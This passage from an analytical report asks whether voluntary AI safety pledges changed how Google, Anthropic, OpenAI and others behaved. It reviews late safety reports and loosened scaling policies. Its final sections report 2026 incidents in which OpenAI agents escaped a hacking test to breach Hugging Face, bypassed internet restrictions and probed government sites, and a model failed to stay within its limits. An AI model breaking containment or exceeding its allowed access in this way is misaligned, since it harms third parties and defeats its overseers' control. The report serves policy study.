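| Google's watermarks for text and video | After autumn 2023 | Listed as progress, but the pledge does not cover text |
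| OpenAI's working group on disclosing dangerous capabilities | After signing | OpenAI says it began the group after making the commitments |
| Stability AI's internal red-teaming programme | June 2024 | Listed as progress, and close to the wording of the pledge |
| OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | August 2024 | Listed as progress, and close to the wording of the pledge |

Stability AI offers the best evidence that the commitments brought other companies up to the leaders' standard. The company signed in September 2023, and told the Brennan Center that it had established an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024 and had hired its first chief information security officer that March. If it had no such programme when it signed, then within nine months it adopted a practice the leaders already had. But Stability AI attributed the programme to its "commitment to responsible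 AI practices", which may not refer to the White House commitments. It had also joined a separate set of child-safety commitments in April 2024, and these may have had more influence.

Stability AI scored zero for internal red-teaming in Wang and colleagues' study. Its model documentation mentioned red-teaming but did not distinguish between tests by its own staff and by outsiders. The scores therefore miss one of the most plausible effects of the commitments.

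OpenAI's working group is another good candidate. The company said it started the group within the Frontier Model Forum after making the commitments, to create a way for AI developers to warn each other confidentially about dangerous capabilities. This closely matches the information-sharing commitment, and a company has less to gain from warning its competitors than from protecting its own secrets. But OpenAI gave no date and described what the mechanism "will aim" to do, so it may not have been working yet.

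Practice across the industry improved most clearly in the labelling of images and audio. At the end of 2024, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all had relevant models, received full marks. OpenAI had joined the steering committee of the main standards body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, in May 2024, and Google and Amazon had joined it too. Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, scored zero. One would expect this pattern if the pledge had worked.

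The election agreement of February 2024 makes that conclusion harder to draw. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its signatories, and in several replies to the Brennan Center, companies treated labels as part of their election work. The agreement and the prospect of deepfakes in an election year both gave companies reasons to act. Microsoft had also helped to found the standards body, and Adobe had formed a related coalition, so both must already have done some work in this area. The White House commitments may have contributed, but the timing does not distinguish their effect from that of these other factors.

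All 16 signatories earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards by joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had set up. By creating the consortium, the government had made its own requirement easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members shared sensitive information about risks there, and did not treat membership alone as enough to earn the separate point for sharing it.

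## What companies did when keeping a pledge became costly

A pledge that asks for nothing new may still do some good later by making an existing practice harder to abandon. A company that stopped publishing safety reports before July 2023 would have disappointed some researchers, but one that stopped after signing the White House commitments would also have broken a promise, which journalists and legislators could hold against it. Simmons and Hopkins made the same argument about governments that signed the IMF treaty. This argument is the best defence of pledges that codify existing practice, and comparing those pledges with what companies were already doing on signing day cannot refute it.

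The defence works only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Suppose breaking a promise would cost a company $4 million in lost trust and business. If the practice pays for itself, the company keeps it with or without a pledge. If dropping the practice would save $10 million, the company drops it and accepts the damage. The pledge changes the outcome only when dropping the practice would save between zero and $4 million.

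The range shrinks further if the company can revise the promise. If criticism of a public revision would cost the company only $1 million, it will revise the promise whenever keeping it would cost more.

A company's good behaviour while a practice is easy to maintain is no evidence that the pledge is the cause. The pledge is tested only when the company has more to gain by dropping the practice, for instance because a rival is moving faster, or less to lose, for instance because the government that sponsored the pledge has lost interest. Both happened between late 2024 and 2026.

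### A new administration in Washington

In November 2024, Donald Trump was about to return to the White House, having promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The voluntary commitments companies had made under Biden were still in effect, because the companies intended them to last until similar regulation came into force. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes what happened when a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to them.

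Inflection, Nvidia and Scale AI confirmed they stood by the commitments. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question. OpenAI, for example, said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, and IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article contains no reply from the other seven.

These answers are a poor guide to what the companies did. Inflection gave one of the clearest endorsements, yet about two months later it told the Brennan Center that it was still exploring ways to involve outside experts in testing its models. Anthropic declined to comment, although it had a public page tracking every commitment it had made. A company might also have kept testing its models as before but avoided the question because it did not want to praise Biden's policy in front of his successor.

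The experts who spoke to FedScoop disagreed about how much would change. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies, and thought safety and compliance would become lower priorities under Trump. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of these areas. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America had never considered the commitments "game-changing", but he expected companies to face less pressure to be open about their training data and the risks of their models.

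The companies' replies to a reporter that November give no evidence of whether the pledge was preventing a retreat. If Zweifel-Keegan was right, the companies had little to gain from dropping the practices, so a weaker penalty would not have tempted them. On Turner Lee's view, any retreat would have appeared later, in the companies' actions rather than their statements.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

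Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test because it involved a practice the company already followed when it signed in Seoul. By May 2024, Google had published test results for its recent models. It had also promised, in the White House commitments, to report publicly on significant new models within their scope. In Seoul it again promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

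On 25 March 2025, ten months after the Seoul pledge, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, saying that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It soon offered the model to all its free users, still without publishing a safety report. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) at the production launch. TIME noted that Google had said it was widening the rollout because it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap".

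Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 9 April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* reported critics' view that Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the activist group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders that had tested each model.

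Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks. Google has a reasonable defence on some points under the text of the commitments. The promise to report publicly has no deadline, so a report three weeks late still satisfies it. Commitment I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* therefore accuses the company of breaking only the spirit of that commitment.

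PauseAI's stronger charge concerns commitment VIII, under which companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, either when asked or in its later reports. This looks like a breach if the commitment applies to each model separately. Google could argue that the commitment only requires a general explanation of how it uses outside testers, and the wording is ambiguous on this point.

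Google finally answered in August, when TIME was preparing to report on the letter. It said it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute, but only after the release, and it named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The pledge probably helped the parliamentarians get this information, because they could cite a specific promise, but by then the public had been using the model for five months.

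Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no report by late August. OpenAI also said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Since the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, OpenAI could skip the report without breaking or revising its promise.

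Google's pledge had only a weak effect in the Gemini case. Google did not publish the report on time when a competitive release was at stake, but the pledge may have made it harder to abandon publication altogether. Google had said it would publish eventually, and nobody can tell whether it would have done so without the White House and Seoul pledges.

### Small changes to Anthropic's policy

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below thresholds the companies set themselves. A company that changes those thresholds in its framework therefore also changes what its promise requires. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. It publishes the old versions and an account of most changes, so outsiders can see when it loosened a rule and what was about to happen at the time.

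The first example is minor. Anthropic's original policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That is plausible, but a company that merely found the rule inconvenient would give the same explanation.

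Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its level 4 standard before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had removed the promise without explicitly flagging this in its main version history, though a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change. Anthropic replied that it did define capability thresholds for level 4. The original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those thresholds. Anthropic says in its changelog that it decided in March 2025 to drop the requirement for such tests, and that keeping it would have added unnecessary complexity.

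Level 3 safeguards came into force two months later. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get it by defeating the model's safeguards than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal the weights.

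Anthropic did not say whether it would have failed the older standard, so it is not certain that the rule would have required it to change anything. But Anthropic probably would not have amended a footnote about insiders in the same month the standard took effect if the footnote made no difference.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the larger revision on 24 February 2026. Until then it had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The third major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains that promise.

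Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

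Anthropic's announcement also gave practical reasons. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available.

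Second, Anthropic doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security that could withstand the most capable states "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risks, in which case Anthropic must delay until it matches them. Neither covers a close race against a less careful rival, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

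Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It revised the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it, though possibly not long before. On 10 February, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

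#### Was the old promise ever binding?

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change, which he had led at Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had always addressed rivals who did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was giving up its ability to change course.

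*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces that language from the "extreme emergency" exception of 2023 to a much broader one in the policy's second version, adopted in October 2024. The broader exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise to pause had therefore depended on competitors for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it, although many readers had not noticed.

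Several readers were angry in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another complained that people had chosen jobs based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

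The most damaging objection in that discussion is that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes will pause only if its leaders think pausing is a good idea, and they would presumably pause then without any commitment. This goes a little too far, because publicly revising a commitment loses a company some trust and exposes it to ridicule, as Anthropic found. Still, the objection suggests that a revisable commitment can influence a company only as much as the company wants to avoid that reaction.

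Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think the old promise made releasing an inadequately protected model riskier for Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Looking ahead, they worry most that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new transparency measures, such as Anthropic's regular reports on overall risk.

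#### The missing reference to Seoul

Anthropic's new policy lets it proceed because its rivals are proceeding, which seems to conflict with its Seoul promise to stop. Neither the policy nor the announcement mentions the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic can defend its revision under the Seoul text, which lets a company's approach "evolve" as long as the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic published its reasons at length. Revision is easy under this provision because a blog post is enough to satisfy it. It is less clear that the provision was meant to cover dropping the promise to stop, rather than changing how a company measures risk or chooses safeguards.

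Anthropic explained its new policy at length to the policy's readers but apparently saw no need to explain to the governments that had announced the international pledge how the policy fits with it. This suggests that the pledge did not weigh heavily on the decision. If it had, one would expect the company to offer that explanation, if only to forestall criticism.

This is the clearest case of a company revising a promise before it could bind. But the same policy seems to have worked when it cost less to follow. Anthropic says the level 3 requirements led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and that it deployed them at a reasonable cost. It also kept its level 3 protections in the new version. This is the company's own account, and it concerns a policy that Anthropic wrote eight months before Seoul. Still, the promise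 held when the cost was moderate and gave way when the expected cost rose, as the example with the $4 million penalty would lead us to expect.

### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some of its most valuable work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, a step it announced on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

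On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

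OpenAI's conduct was consistent with its promise in Seoul to stop when its safeguards were inadequate. But the reported reasons for stopping were the incidents and the test results, which would have been good reasons to stop without any pledge. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to think about lawsuits, customers and its own security. OpenAI was also under outside pressure by September, when a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

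The evidence of influence is stronger for OpenAI's own framework than for the Seoul text. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cyber risk. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. A threshold OpenAI had set in advance was at least part of the reason for the pause, though the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier and the company might have tightened its controls anyway.

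The threshold looks less powerful in light of what happened next. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later began releasing it to selected customers with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. The release was compatible with the Seoul promise if those restrictions reduced the risk enough. Crossing the published threshold slowed the release and changed its terms, but the unplanned incidents led to the broadest halts.

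OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety. They are consistent with a binding pledge, but they would look the same if OpenAI had never signed anything in Seoul, so they provide almost no evidence of the pledge's effect. Learning more would require internal records from August and September showing whether anyone involved in the decisions mentioned the pledge, and whether it changed what they did.

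### Restraint that nobody reports

All these cases became public because something went wrong or a company announced a change. When a pledge stops a company from backtracking, it usually produces no news. Suppose a manager proposes cutting outside tests to save three weeks, but drops the idea after a company lawyer points out that the company has promised to run them. The company runs the tests as usual, and outsiders see no change from the year before. This could have happened a dozen times at each signatory without showing up in the evidence above.

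It may be just as common for a company to publish its report but quietly run fewer tests or give its testers less time. The report can keep the same headings, so outsiders would not easily notice that it had become less honest. Google's delay, by contrast, was conspicuous because a document was missing.

The companies in the costly cases are also unusual because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the three signatories that already had safety frameworks when they signed in Seoul. Anthropic attracted more criticism than Mistral partly because it had made a precise promise and published each revision, while Mistral never wrote a framework and so had none to weaken. These cases can show whether a pledge keeps early adopters from weakening their practices, but not whether it helped other signatories keep practices they had only just adopted.

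Better records would help, especially examples of people dropping a plan because it would have broken a rule. Anthropic's files might contain some, because its 2026 policy requires the company to investigate staff reports of possible violations, update its board on them every quarter, and commission an outside review of its main procedures about once a year. The policy includes no commitment to publish those files, and they would mostly concern Anthropic's own rules, not the ones it accepted in Seoul.
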